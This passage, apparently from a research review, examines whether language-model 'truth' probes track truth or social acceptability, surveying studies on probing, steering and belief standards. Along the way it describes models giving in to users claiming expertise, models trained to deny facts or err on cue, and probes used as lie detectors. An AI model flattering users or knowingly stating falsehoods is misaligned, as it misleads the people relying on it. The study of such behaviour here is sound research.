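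These results are evidence against the probe having found "true and contains no negation", or merely whether words usually go together. They aren't evidence against it having found social acceptability, because people would also object to "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

The termite example does a little more to distinguish truth from common belief. The fact about the termites appears only in the prompt, so no textbook mentions it and most people have no belief about it. A signal for common belief therefore couldn't identify the right answer. But people disapprove of estate agents who lie to buyers, so a signal for social acceptability still could.

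### From facts to good conduct

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one truth direction covers five very different kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within works of fiction, and ethical conduct. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes fitted on any one kind worked well on the others. The signal is therefore unlikely to be based on an encyclopedic style or on how easily a statement can be checked online.

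The result for ethical conduct, however, is what we would expect if the signal partly followed acceptability. One "true" statement in that set is "I told the jury the correct information", where "true" means that people generally recognise the behaviour as ethical. Nobody can check whether the imaginary speaker did this, so we would expect a signal for approval, but not one for truth alone, to separate good conduct from bad. The model might also have a broad signal for "correct" or "good" that contributes to both truth and approval. To check, researchers could fit a direction for approval on statements that are all true, remove it from the activations, and see whether a probe fitted on facts still works on ethical conduct.

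The probes were poor at detecting when the model gave in to users. Ying and colleagues recorded the model's answers to science and mathematics questions, then asked again as a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. Probes fitted on ordinary truths scored about 0.55 at telling cases where the model switched to the user's answer from cases where it kept its own. That is barely above chance, so the signal was about as high when the model gave in as when it didn't.

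This is some evidence that a truth signal may not survive flattery. The signal might follow the user's opinion, but some of the model's first answers may also have been guesses. The probes did better in models that had only been pretrained, scoring 0.74 in two Llama models, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 in the finetuned versions. Finetuning can apparently change which statements the signal covers, even though Du and colleagues found that the direction for simple facts survives it.

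Another test used a prompt that told the model to pretend to be dishonest, and counted a false statement as the right response. A probe that tracks literal truth should score close to 0 on this test, and one that tracks doing what the prompt asks should score close to 1. The ordinary truth probes again scored about 0.55, which fits neither prediction.

A probe fitted on all the sets together did well on each. Ying and colleagues conclude that models contain both general and narrow truth directions, and that a probe fitted on one kind of statement picks up a mixture of them. They also say that a general direction might be a combination of narrow ones. So a probe that does well on all the sets may still be detecting a mix of truth and approval.

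### Statements that are neither true nor false

Most probes can only classify a statement as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, object that a model may have no information either way. A statement about a city may be false according to a map even though the model has never learned anything about that city, in which case the label reflects only what the experimenter knows.

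Researchers tested 16 models on statements about real cities, medicines and word meanings, and on statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Ordinary two-way probes often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false, even with an added procedure that let them abstain. Probes with a third category, "neither", did much better. The researchers also found that the directions for "true" and "false" aren't exact opposites, so a low score for truth doesn't imply a high score for falsehood.

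A three-way probe can rule out the possibility that it has found "true or ambiguous" instead of truth, at least where the ambiguity comes from a lack of information. But it can't distinguish truth from social acceptability, because a signal for what people accept would have the same three values. People accept that Riga is in Latvia, reject that it is in Estonia, and have no view about Staakess.

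### Balancing out the look of an answer

Bhandari and colleagues tried to stop probes from relying on shortcuts such as the length of an answer. They added the word "True" or "False" after each model-written answer and fitted probes to detect whether the added word was right. Correct and incorrect answers each appeared equally often with each word, so neither the answer nor the added word alone could predict the label. When fitted on one set of trivia questions and tested on two others, these probes did better than ordinary probes in five of six comparisons. For Gemma-2-2b, the scores rose from 0.65 to 0.74 on one set and from 0.54 to 0.65 on the other.

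The balancing is incomplete. Suppose 70% of correct answers are short and 70% of wrong ones are long. A probe could then classify the label as correct whenever "True" follows a short answer or "False" follows a long one, and it would be right 70% of the time. The researchers' best probes are non-linear and can learn such combinations. A probe could use acceptability in the same way, because "True" would usually be the correct label for an accepted answer and "False" for a rejected one.

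### Whether acceptability survives

The table sets out which rivals each approach removes and why acceptability remains.

| Approach | Rivals it removes | Why acceptability still fits |
|---|---|---|
| Negated statements (Bürger and colleagues; Bao and colleagues) | True and contains no negation; words that usually go together | "Not" usually reverses acceptability as well |
| Facts given only in a prompt (Bürger and colleagues) | Commonly believed; asserted in textbooks | People disapprove of the lies |
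| Five kinds of truth (Ying and colleagues) | Encyclopedic style; easy to verify online | Approval would also separate good conduct from bad |
| A "neither" category (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad) | True or ambiguous | People have no view about invented things |
| Balanced labels (Bhandari and colleagues) | Direct use of an answer's length or style | Accepted answers are usually the correct ones |

None of them rules out social acceptability as what the probe found, because none uses many statements on which truth and acceptability disagree. More topics, more models and higher accuracy can't make up for that. In the illustration with 1,000 statements, adding 10,000 on which truth and acceptability agree would only raise the acceptability probe's score.

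A few statements that are true but unwelcome, or false but acceptable, would distinguish the two probes much better. On ten of them, the imperfect truth probe should get about nine right and the acceptability probe none. These statements are hard to label without relying on general agreement. An experimenter can rely on neuroscientists to label the brain myth, but then the probe may have found what scientists accept rather than what is true. A calculation or a direct measurement would give a label that doesn't depend on what anyone accepts.

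## Tests on statements where truth and acceptability disagree

Unwelcome truths are hard to label, so researchers have mostly built tests in which truth differs from something they can control, such as the answer a model has learned to give. These tests can show that an internal signal does more than predict the model's answer. Only a few come close to separating truth from what people find acceptable to say.

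### Models trained to err on cue

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, finetuned eight models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". On addition problems, for example, they trained the models to label a sum true in "Bob" prompts only if its first digit was one too high, as in 21 + 32 = 63. They finetuned each model separately on 12 sets of questions, which gave them 96 models.

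The researchers fitted probes only on Alice's prompts, where the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, and then applied them to Bob's prompts, where the two differ. They measured success as

recovered gap = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the score of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best kind of probe recovered 89% of the gap between them, and 75% when it was trained only on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest.

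In one set of prompts, the question is whether Bob *thinks* a city is in the Northern hemisphere, so the literal answer depends on Bob's belief. The best probes nevertheless recovered about 90% of the gap towards the city's real location, so they tracked geography rather than the literal answer.

Probes on the middle layers usually followed the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output. Someone who probed only a late layer could easily conclude that the model no longer represented the truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* reports the same difference between layers and recommends applying one fixed probe in every condition before concluding that a model's representation has changed.

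These results separate truth from the model's output and from the role it is playing, but not from acceptability, because everyone would accept the correct sum and reject Bob's.

The common safeguard of discarding questions that a model gets wrong can make acceptability harder to test. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) evaluates eight earlier probes on models that play characters who deny facts. To make sure that a model knows each fact, the researchers ask the ordinary assistant each question five times and discard any question on which its answer isn't true. This is sensible for studying lies, but it also removes every question on which the assistant repeats a popular falsehood, so the assistant's usual answer is true on all the questions that remain.

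### Falsehoods that people once believed

Sturgeon and colleagues' historical statements come closer to separating truth from common belief. Their truth probe gave an average score of +0.41 to statements that are true today and that people of the period accepted, −1.10 to falsehoods those people believed, and −0.97 to falsehoods they would have rejected. If past belief raised the score, the believed falsehoods should have scored higher than the rejected ones, but they scored slightly lower.

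The separate direction for what the figure would have accepted distinguished falsehoods the figure would have believed from ones the figure would have rejected with 95.2% accuracy. Part of that accuracy may come from the kind of statement involved. The instructions for writing the rejected falsehoods asked for invented historical events, among other things, while the believed ones include outdated theories, so a probe could do fairly well by recognising an old theory.

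But hardly anyone still believes in the aether or would approve of a textbook that taught it, so a signal for present-day belief or acceptability would also give it a low score. The result rules out only a signal that tracks past beliefs.

Testing present-day belief requires current misconceptions and a measurement of how many people hold them. *Can Factual Statements be Deceptive?* (2024) shows how to measure belief by having 151 people rate, on a five-point scale, how much they believed true or false answers to 50 questions from TruthfulQA. Researchers could fit one probe to the truth of each answer and another to its average belief rating. They could also collect acceptability ratings by asking people how they would react if a colleague said the sentence aloud. They would first have to check the truth labels because, according to *HalluLens* (2025), some of TruthfulQA's official answers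 are wrong or outdated. No published study seems to have compared probes for truth, current belief and acceptability on the same misconceptions.

Sturgeon and colleagues found that atrocity denials shifted towards "true" after they finetuned a model on bad medical advice, which also hints that approval can affect a truth signal. Finetuning another model on insecure code had a similar effect, so the medical content wasn't essential. When challenged, the Llama model trained on medical advice defended its false claims 56% of the time and ordinary truths only 35% of the time.

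The original signal may have partly reflected disapproval of these statements, and the training may have removed that disapproval. Alternatively, the model may have come to represent the denials as true. If the first explanation is right, then before any such training, condemned falsehoods should score lower than neutral falsehoods that the model can identify as false just as reliably. Testing this requires only the original model and two matched lists of statements.

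### Facts that a government disapproves of

Some models have learned to deny unwelcome truths outside any experiment. Chinese developers train their models to censor subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) tested two Qwen3 models with 90 questions on 12 such subjects. They chose questions that the larger model answered least accurately.

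The models seem to have learned many of the facts. Over ten attempts at each question, the smaller model's answers included 26% of the facts the researchers were looking for. After finetuning on examples of honesty unrelated to China, its answers included 73%.

The researchers built a probe from pairs of prompts with the same answer, such as the statement that the blue whale is the world's largest mammal. In one prompt of each pair, the user asked for accurate information, and in the other, for false information. The researchers then applied the probe to the models' own answers about censored subjects.

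| | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| False answers that the probe flagged | 86% | 69% |
| Truthful answers that the probe flagged | 43% | 3% |
| Probe's accuracy, averaged over false and truthful answers | 71% | 83% |
| Accuracy when the same model judged the answers | 86% | 83% |
| Accuracy when an uncensored model judged them | 92% | 96% |

If the signal followed official approval, the probe should have passed the false answers and flagged the truthful ones. In the smaller model, it did nearly the opposite. The result for the larger model is less clear, because the probe flagged almost half of the truthful answers. It might have been responding to official disapproval, or to sensitive subjects in general. The researchers set its threshold so that it flagged only 1% of answers in ordinary conversations, most of which are unlike an answer about Tiananmen Square.

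The result is limited evidence about truth for two reasons. First, the probe's training pairs contain the same sentence twice, so their labels record what the user asked for, and the probe may detect an intention to deceive. Second, "acceptable" here means acceptable to the Chinese government. The true account is acceptable in most English-language writing about Tiananmen Square, so a signal for acceptability in the wider body of text would also pass this test.

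A better version would compare two communities of writers by fitting a probe on ordinary facts in both English and Chinese, then applying it to the same censored facts in each language. If the model knows those facts equally well in both languages, a probe that tracks truth should give them similar scores in both, while one that tracks acceptability should give lower scores in the language whose writers more often condemn the statements.

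### Political opinions and a score trained on facts

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, looked for a link between truth and political approval in reward models, which score answers during preference finetuning. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to score true statements above false ones, using four datasets of facts. They removed the few political examples they found, then used the models to score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics.

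The left-leaning statements got higher average scores in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, and the gap was usually wider in larger models. To check whether writing style was responsible, the researchers trained a much simpler model that uses only short runs of words. It reproduced the pattern on one of the four datasets, so style probably explains that case but not most of the others. The left-leaning advantage was strong on labour unions, but right-leaning statements scored higher on taxes and the death penalty.

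Many of these statements are opinions, which have no agreed truth value, so their ranking by a score trained on facts must reflect something else. It could reflect approval among the people who wrote the training text, or the truth of the factual claims that opinions often rest on. For example, a statement in favour of renewable energy may assume that burning coal warms the climate, which is true. The study also measures the output of models that the researchers had trained to give such scores, so it doesn't show how a truth direction in the original model would rank the statements.

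It therefore doesn't separate truth from political acceptability, but it gives a reason to try. A suitable test would use established facts, half of them unwelcome on the left and half unwelcome on the right. A signal for truth should score both groups alike, while one that partly follows political approval should score one group higher.

Approval can affect a model's judgements about unrelated qualities. *Value Entanglement* (2026) reports that the moral content of a sentence influences how some models rate its grammar and economic value. The pleasantness of the sentence doesn't explain the effect on grammar, though it may explain part of the effect on economic value in some models. The study used ratings and did not test truth. But if a model can rate a sentence as more grammatical because it describes a kind act, approval might affect a signal for truth in the same way.

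### Truth in a context, or deference to it

A truth direction also responds to what the rest of the prompt says. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, measured this with school science questions. One asks whether New York has its shortest days in December or June. Before the answer, the prompt gives premises such as "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" and says that each is correct or incorrect. These are the average scores from one probe on Llama-2-7B, which the researchers had fitted on questions without premises:

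| Answer | Prompt calls the premises correct | Prompt calls the premises incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Right (December) | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Wrong (June) | 0.24 | 0.41 |

The prompt's assertions have a large effect on the scores but don't fully determine them. The two columns would be the same if the signal depended only on the model's own knowledge of New York. If it depended only on the prompt's assertions, calling the premises incorrect should have removed their support for December or turned them into evidence against it.

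This could be truth relative to a context or deference to the text, depending on the subject. In the study's other dataset, the premises describe a picture that the model can't see. If a prompt says four children are playing in water, the model has good reason to think they are wet, so a signal for truth should rise. But a model can already know where New York is. Lowering the score for December because a prompt denies a familiar fact looks like deference, although the model might instead be working out what would follow if the denial were right, and the probe can't distinguish between the two.

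Part of the signal's sensitivity to context is error. Premises that were unrelated or made of random characters changed this probe's scores by about as much as relevant ones, even though random characters contain no evidence about daylight and no view to defer to. The effect of these premises was roughly half to two-thirds as large for probes fitted with premises present.

Finetuning appears to make models defer more to the prompt. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, the instruction-tuned version's probe scores depended more on whether the prompt affirmed or denied a premise than the pretrained version's did. So a false prompt may more easily cause errors in a probe on a chat model. These results compare truth with what the text asserts, not with social acceptability, since none of the premises was unwelcome to anyone.

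In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found a stronger effect in Gemma 3 27B. They first fitted a direction that separated correct from incorrect answers to simple questions. When they told the model that it was "opposite day" and every answer should be reversed, the direction reversed, as did a similar direction for ethics. Both directions had apparently tracked which answer was appropriate in the situation. They then added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data and found a factuality direction that such instructions didn't reverse.

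Even this direction changed during conversations. In one, a ready-made script that the researchers pasted in, the model promotes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. After a few turns, false answers about chakras scored as more factual than true ones, while scores on basic science stayed about the same. The change was much weaker after science-fiction stories. A story about a civilisation inside the sun had almost no effect, so strange claims in the text aren't enough to cause the change.

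A signal for what the listener finds acceptable might behave like this, since a user who enjoys talking about chakras would welcome the false answers. But in another script, two copies of a model argue about whether they are conscious, and the scores switch back and forth with the side the model is taking, even though each copy's opponent rejects what it says. The model's role explains this result better than the listener's approval does.

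It is unclear why the signal moved so little when Sturgeon and colleagues had their models play historical figures. Sturgeon and colleagues mostly read the signal when the statement was in the user's message, whereas Lampinen and colleagues read it in the model's own answer. But moving the statement to the model's turn didn't change Sturgeon and colleagues' results much. The two studies also used different models and kinds of question. Running the chakra script on Llama 3.3 70B with both probes would be a good start.

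### True statements that mislead

Another test uses half-truths. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, gives the example of Mr Bronston. When an examiner asked him whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, he replied that his company had had one for about six months. This was true, but it falsely suggested that he had never had a personal account.

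Berger wrote an honest, a false, and a misleading but not false answer to each of 97 questions. For example, the misleading answer to "What industry does Broadcom work in?" is that Broadcom originally manufactured LEDs. Berger then fitted two kinds of truth probe to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. One kind was trained on single statements, and the other on statements that answered a question in a short dialogue. Berger tested each kind on answers in the format it was trained on. The ranges cover the three models.

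| Answers that the probe flagged | Single statements | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| False | 79–84% | 65–84% |
| Misleading but not false | 47–57% | 64–83% |
| Honest | 18–28% | 5–19% |

The probes in the first column caught many fewer misleading answers than lies. This does not count against the idea that they follow acceptability, because they saw only the answers. People disapprove of misleading answers as well as lies, so a signal for acceptability should flag both when the question is included. But nobody would object to "Broadcom originally manufactured LEDs" on its own, because it misleads only as a reply to a particular question. Without that question, truth and acceptability both predict that the probe should pass it.

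The dialogues are a fairer test, and their results lean slightly towards acceptability. The probes flagged misleading answers far more often than honest ones, although neither kind is false. In Mistral, they flagged 83% of misleading answers but only 65% of lies. A signal for the literal truth of the sentence wouldn't produce this pattern. Berger suggests that the dialogue probes may have picked up deceptiveness or the purpose of an answer as well as its truth.

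The probe may instead treat any off-topic answer as false, since its training dialogues contained direct answers and many of the misleading answers don't address the question. For example, one answer to the question of what a hippopotamus eats is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. The Mistral probe was also right about only 61% of ordinary true and false answers, which makes its high figure hard to interpret.

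Keeping the same answer but changing the question would help separate truth from acceptability. "Broadcom originally manufactured LEDs" is a good reply to someone who asks what Broadcom first made, but a misleading one to someone who asks what industry it is in. The statement is equally true and equally relevant to Broadcom in both cases, so a signal for truth should stay the same, while a signal for acceptability should fall after the second question. Berger's design separates truth from honest conversation, which is closer to acceptability than most of the other correlates tested, but it doesn't include truths that people would rather not hear.

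### A corpus that crosses truth with approval

Researchers could write a corpus in which truth doesn't correlate with belief, frequency or approval. Suppose it describes an island with 8,000 invented plants. Half are poisonous and half are sacred, independently, so there are 2,000 plants in each of the four combinations. The islanders like to hear sacred plants praised and the others criticised.

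Marrel, for example, is both sacred and poisonous, so the false statement "Marrel is safe to eat" is socially acceptable and the true statement "Marrel is poisonous" is not. For a poisonous plant that isn't sacred, the true statement is the acceptable one. There are two statements about each plant, 16,000 in all, with 4,000 for each combination of truth and acceptability.

No document labels a claim as true, false, polite or rude. The documents show whether a claim is true only through later events, as when someone eats marrel at lunch and is ill by the evening, and whether it is approved of only through people's reactions, as when the room goes quiet or the speaker gets another invitation. Doctors, teachers and newspapers share the islanders' tastes, so approval isn't tied to any one style. Every statement appears as often as its opposite, and half of the islanders privately believe each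 one, so neither frequency nor common belief predicts whether a statement is true or approved of.

The test statements are about 1,000 plants for which nobody in the corpus makes either statement. The model can learn only whether these plants are sacred and what happened to people who ate them. Before scoring a test statement, the researchers would check that the model can predict both who will fall ill and how listeners would react.

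An existing open model could show what today's truth directions follow. Researchers would fit a direction on ordinary facts, keep it fixed, and then train the model further on the island corpus. The method is practical. *Social Priors* (2026) describes a direction fitted on Qwen3-32B using statements about cities and Spanish translations, which the researchers then applied to 15 finetuned models. It still scored between 0.94 and 1.00 at separating ordinary true and false statements. They also negated the claims that each model had learned, as a check that the scores reversed. Slocum and colleagues' implanted facts show that further training can change how a truth probe scores particular statements, so the island corpus should have an effect. The explanations predict different ones:

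| What the signal follows | True, welcome | True, unwelcome | False, welcome | False, unwelcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | High | High | Low | Low |
| Approval | High | Low | High | Low |
| A sum of the two | High | Middle | Middle | Low |
| Truth and approval together | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Frequency or common belief | Same | Same | Same | Same |

Small models trained from scratch could show why a signal forms. All of them would be trained on the same records of illnesses and sacred plants, so the facts available to them would be the same. Their corpora would differ in what follows an islander's claim. In one corpus, 90% of the passages would describe the meal and 10% the listeners' reaction. A second would have equal numbers of each, and a third would reverse the proportions of the first. The researchers would fit a probe only on statements where truth and approval agree, then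 test which of the two it tracks on statements where they disagree.

If models track truth because it helps them predict text, the signal should follow truth most closely in the first corpus and approval most closely in the third. If it follows truth equally well in all three, something other than truth's usefulness for predicting the next passage produces it. If it follows approval even when 90% of the passages depend on the meal, something makes approval easier to learn, and researchers should first check the corpus for a flaw.

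If finetuning produces the signal, the pretrained model should have no clear signal for either truth or acceptability. An acceptability signal should then appear in a copy of the model finetuned on islanders' ratings of how pleasing its answers are, and a truth signal in a copy rewarded only when people who follow its advice stay well. If the pretrained model already has a truth signal, testing the first copy would also show whether ratings can turn that signal into one for acceptability or only change what the model says.

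On the island, truth and approval agree half the time, far less often than in real text. Raising the agreement to 90% and then 99% would show how often the two must differ for a model to keep representing them separately.

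## Whether the model uses the signal that probes find

A probe shows only that a signal is present, whatever property the signal follows. A shop's receipts record the time of every sale, so they can be used to work out when the shop is busiest, even if the owner has never done so. Similarly, a model's activations could contain information about truth that the model doesn't use.

Whether a model uses a signal is evidence about why the signal formed. If it formed because it helped the model predict text or earn reward, changing it should change what the model writes, and removing it should make the model worse at some task. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a signal can form for one reason and later serve another. Birds need feathers to fly, but feathers probably first evolved for something else, such as warmth. A signal can also form as a by-product, as the truth direction did in Ravfogel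 and colleagues' simplest model.

### Information, use and misrepresentation

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) gives three conditions for saying that a model's activations represent a property, and a test for each.

The *information* condition requires that the activations carry information about the property. In Harding's notation, Z is the property, h is the activation, and the information is

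I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

A probe's average loss can't be lower than H(Z | h), so a low loss guarantees that the activations contain information about truth. For example, if half the statements are true, H(Z) is 1 bit, and an average loss of 0.2 bits means that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of this information.

The *use* condition requires the model's output to get worse when an experimenter destroys only this information. The intervention should make every plausible probe for the property less certain and leave the results of probes for other properties roughly unchanged.

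The *misrepresentation* condition requires that an activation can be wrong. Suppose BERT, an early Google language model, classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it has stored "waltzes" as a verb. Changing the stored part of speech to noun should then make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

The last two conditions are hard to apply to truth. To show that a model uses information about truth, an experimenter has to remove that information from the activations without disturbing information about social acceptability. Harding accepts that two properties may be so closely correlated in the training data that nobody can change one without changing the other. In some such cases, it may be "genuinely indeterminate" which of them the activations represent.

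Whether a model's internal state counts as wrong also depends on the task. Suppose its "true" signal is high for the myth that people use only ten percent of their brains. Lowering the signal should improve the output if the task is to answer questions correctly, which means the original signal misrepresented the claim. But if the task is to predict what people write about brains, lowering it may make the output worse, and by the same test the original signal was not a mistake. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that tying representation to particular tasks makes it less general, and argues that the possibility of misrepresentation need not be a condition for representation.

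### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal state belief-like, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: the state is mostly right on questions where we expect the model to know the answer.
- *Coherence*: the state is consistent across negations, rephrasings and combinations such as "A and B".
- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading the state works on different subjects.
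- *Use*: the model relies on the state, as it would on a belief, to work out what to write.

In their main example, a prompt says that it is raining and offers a choice between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. An experimenter then pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false". If the model now recommends the newspaper, because it gives some temporary protection, that is evidence that the model uses the signal. The other standards require that the sentence score as true before this change, that its negation score as false, and that the same direction also work for "75 is bigger than 50".

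A hypothetical uncle whose yes-or-no forecasts are always wrong shows why all four are needed. His family could always be right by assuming the opposite, so his forecasts carry as much information as perfect ones. They meet Harding's information condition but fail the standard of accuracy, although Herrmann and Levinstein say the two correspond. If he is wrong about every subject, his forecasts are also uniform, and his family can use them.

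We can catch a forecaster who is always wrong by checking his forecasts for coherence once they include "and". Suppose it will rain tomorrow but not snow. He says that it won't rain, that it will snow, and that it will both rain and snow. The first and third forecasts contradict each other, which we can see without waiting for tomorrow's weather.

On simple forecasts, a probe fitted with labels couldn't distinguish the uncle from an expert, because the fitting would automatically reverse his answers. An intervention could reveal the difference. If pushing the umbrella sentence towards what the probe classifies as true made the model choose the newspaper, the model would be using the signal in reverse.

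### Whether true beliefs explain success

Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy because they think true beliefs should partly explain why models perform so well. They consider requiring only reasonable beliefs, since a developer controls everything a model reads and could mislead it completely. They reject this mainly because reasonableness is harder to test, but also because "True beliefs, not merely reasonable ones, lead to success."

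That is clearly right for someone standing in the rain, but the rain doesn't affect a model that recommends an umbrella. The model's answer succeeds if a rater approves of it or it matches an answer key. People accept that umbrellas keep them dry, so the belief's acceptance explains the model's success here as well as its truth does.

A different prompt could show whether a model relies on what is true or on what many people believe. Suppose a pianist enjoys cracking her knuckles and would stop only if it caused arthritis, as many people wrongly believe it does. A model that relies on what is true should tell her to carry on, while one that relies on common belief should tell her to stop. True beliefs explain success if doctors score the answers, but accepted beliefs may explain it better if members of the public do.

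The claim is therefore strongest for tasks whose results can be checked without relying on opinion, such as writing a program that has to run, and much weaker for predicting ordinary text.

### Swapping true for false

Marks and Tegmark carried out the best-known test of use in 2023. They showed LLaMA-2 models statements about what Spanish words mean, each followed by "This statement is:", and measured how much more probable "TRUE" was than "FALSE". Then they added a truth direction to the activations of false statements, or subtracted it from those of true ones, and measured the difference again. The effect is

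effect = (difference after − difference before) / (usual difference for the opposite kind − difference before)

An effect of 0 means nothing changed. An effect of 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it usually labels true ones, or the reverse.

| Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and their negations, difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
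| Cities and their negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The first row is strong evidence that the models use something along this direction, since a direction fitted on cities almost completely switched their verdicts about Spanish words. But this establishes little about truth, because in the last row, a direction fitted on nonfactual text, which separates only likely words from unlikely ones, had more than half the effect in the smaller model. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because likely statements about Spanish words are nearly always true. A direction for what people accept could succeed for the same reason.

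The experiment also prompts the models to judge truth. It shows that they use the signal when they have to write "TRUE" or "FALSE", which is a small part of what they do. It doesn't show that they use the signal to predict an ordinary paragraph, as they should if they learned it because it helps prediction.

### The best direction for reading and for pushing

Logistic regression, a standard way of fitting a probe, classified the Spanish statements about as well as the difference of averages did, but pushing activations along its direction had much less effect in the 13-billion-parameter model. To see how this can happen, suppose an activation has two numbers. Truth adds 1 to the first, and a sentence's length adds an equal amount to each. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels out length. But true and false statements differ on average only in the first number.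 Pushing along the probe's direction would also lower the second number, which would change the activation's information about length.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two, given by

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

Here Σ describes how activations vary among statements with the same label. A small λ gives a direction that corrects strongly for this variation, as the best probe does in the example, and a very large λ gives the uncorrected difference between the averages. To keep the comparison fair, they adjusted each push so that it changed the model's predictions on unrelated Wikipedia sentences by the same amount.

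In experiments on three models from different developers, the direction in the activations that best detected a concept was not the one that best changed the model's output when activations were pushed along it. This was true in every model for both concepts tested, truthfulness and positive or negative sentiment. The best direction for pushing was closer to the difference between the average activations for the concept's two classes, such as true and false statements. The pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. A highly accurate probe may therefore be a poor guide to what the model uses, and an intervention may fail only because it used the wrong direction.

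Ying and colleagues found a similar difference between general and narrow truth directions. They shifted Llama-3.1-8B's activations along each direction while it answered 1,024 factual questions, and measured the ratio of the correct answer's probability to that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised the logarithm of this ratio by 0.05 on average, which increases the ratio by about 5%. The general direction lowered the logarithm by 0.07. They suggest that a general direction may only be a sum of narrow ones, which a probe can read but the model does not use. That would count against the idea that a general signal formed because it was useful. But the effects are small, and they fitted the general direction partly on cases of flattery, which may have made it less suitable for factual questions.

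Both studies found it hard to turn wrong answers into right ones. Ying and colleagues' directions had almost no effect where the model initially preferred the wrong answer. Sadeghi and Becker pushed models towards "unknown" on trivia questions. The models then declined to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often where their wrong answers had varied between attempts, but only 2 to 5 points more often where they had kept giving the same wrong answer.

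The same push can have opposite effects in different conversations. Lampinen and colleagues found that pushing along one direction made a model answer "yes" to factual questions when nothing came before them. After the long conversation about chakras, the same push made the model answer "no" to questions about chakras. So a model may use the same signal differently in different settings.

### A study that applies all four standards

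Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*. They fitted probes to whole activations and to single attention heads, the parts of a layer that each collect information from earlier tokens. Large models did well on accuracy, and pushing activations along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models wrote. Probes fitted on varied data worked across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. The results for single heads were particularly encouraging. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical theories.

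Meeting all four standards is better evidence than a successful probe alone, because the uncle or an unused signal would fail at least one. But a signal for what people accept could also meet all four, since it would be accurate on undisputed facts, usually coherent under negation, uniform across subjects and useful for deciding what to write. The standards help establish that a model has a belief-like state, but not whether that state follows truth or acceptance.

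### Signals that models carry without using

Models seem to make little or no use of some signals that probes find. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) describes a direction in Llama-3.1-70B that varies with how uncertain the model is about its next word. The researchers pushed activations towards levels of uncertainty that differed by up to 0.93, but the model's actual uncertainty changed by only 0.04 to 0.06. Pushing along a direction for how surprising the text was had roughly the full effect. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe could detect how expert a model's audience was, but pushing along that direction did not change the model's answers.

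*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a case closer to truth. The difference between average activations gave a direction that perfectly separated real names from invented ones. Pushing activations along this direction should have made the model more willing to say that it didn't recognise an invented name, but the model made up more facts. The direction apparently reflected differences in how the researchers had worded the prompts.

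### When outputs and probes disagree

If a model always used the signal that a probe finds, its answers should usually agree with the probe. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, examined why they often don't, using two early models and three sets of questions. These are the results for the larger model, GPT-J:

| Percentage correct | Questions people typed into a search engine | School science | True or false claims |
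|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers | 61.8 | 84.1 | 50.4 |
| Probe | 62.5 | 88.6 | 71.0 |
| Both combined | 62.7 | 90.5 | 71.3 |

Liu and colleagues reserve the word "deception", in quotation marks, for cases where the probe is confidently right and the model's answer is confidently wrong, which might suggest that the model knew better than it answered. These cases were rare except on the true-or-false claims, where the probe also made many errors. More often, the model was confidently wrong while the probe was unsure, or each did better on different questions. Combining them therefore beat either alone on the science questions.

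So the probe and these models' answers each seem to have depended on some information that the other did not. The comparison also favours the probe, because it learned from many labelled examples and the model answered without any. When the researchers finetuned the smaller model on correct answers, it beat the probe by 6.9 percentage points on science and 4.0 on the true-or-false claims, but lost to it by 1.7 on the search questions. Much of the gap may therefore have arisen because the model had not been trained on these tasks.

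### Removing the signal

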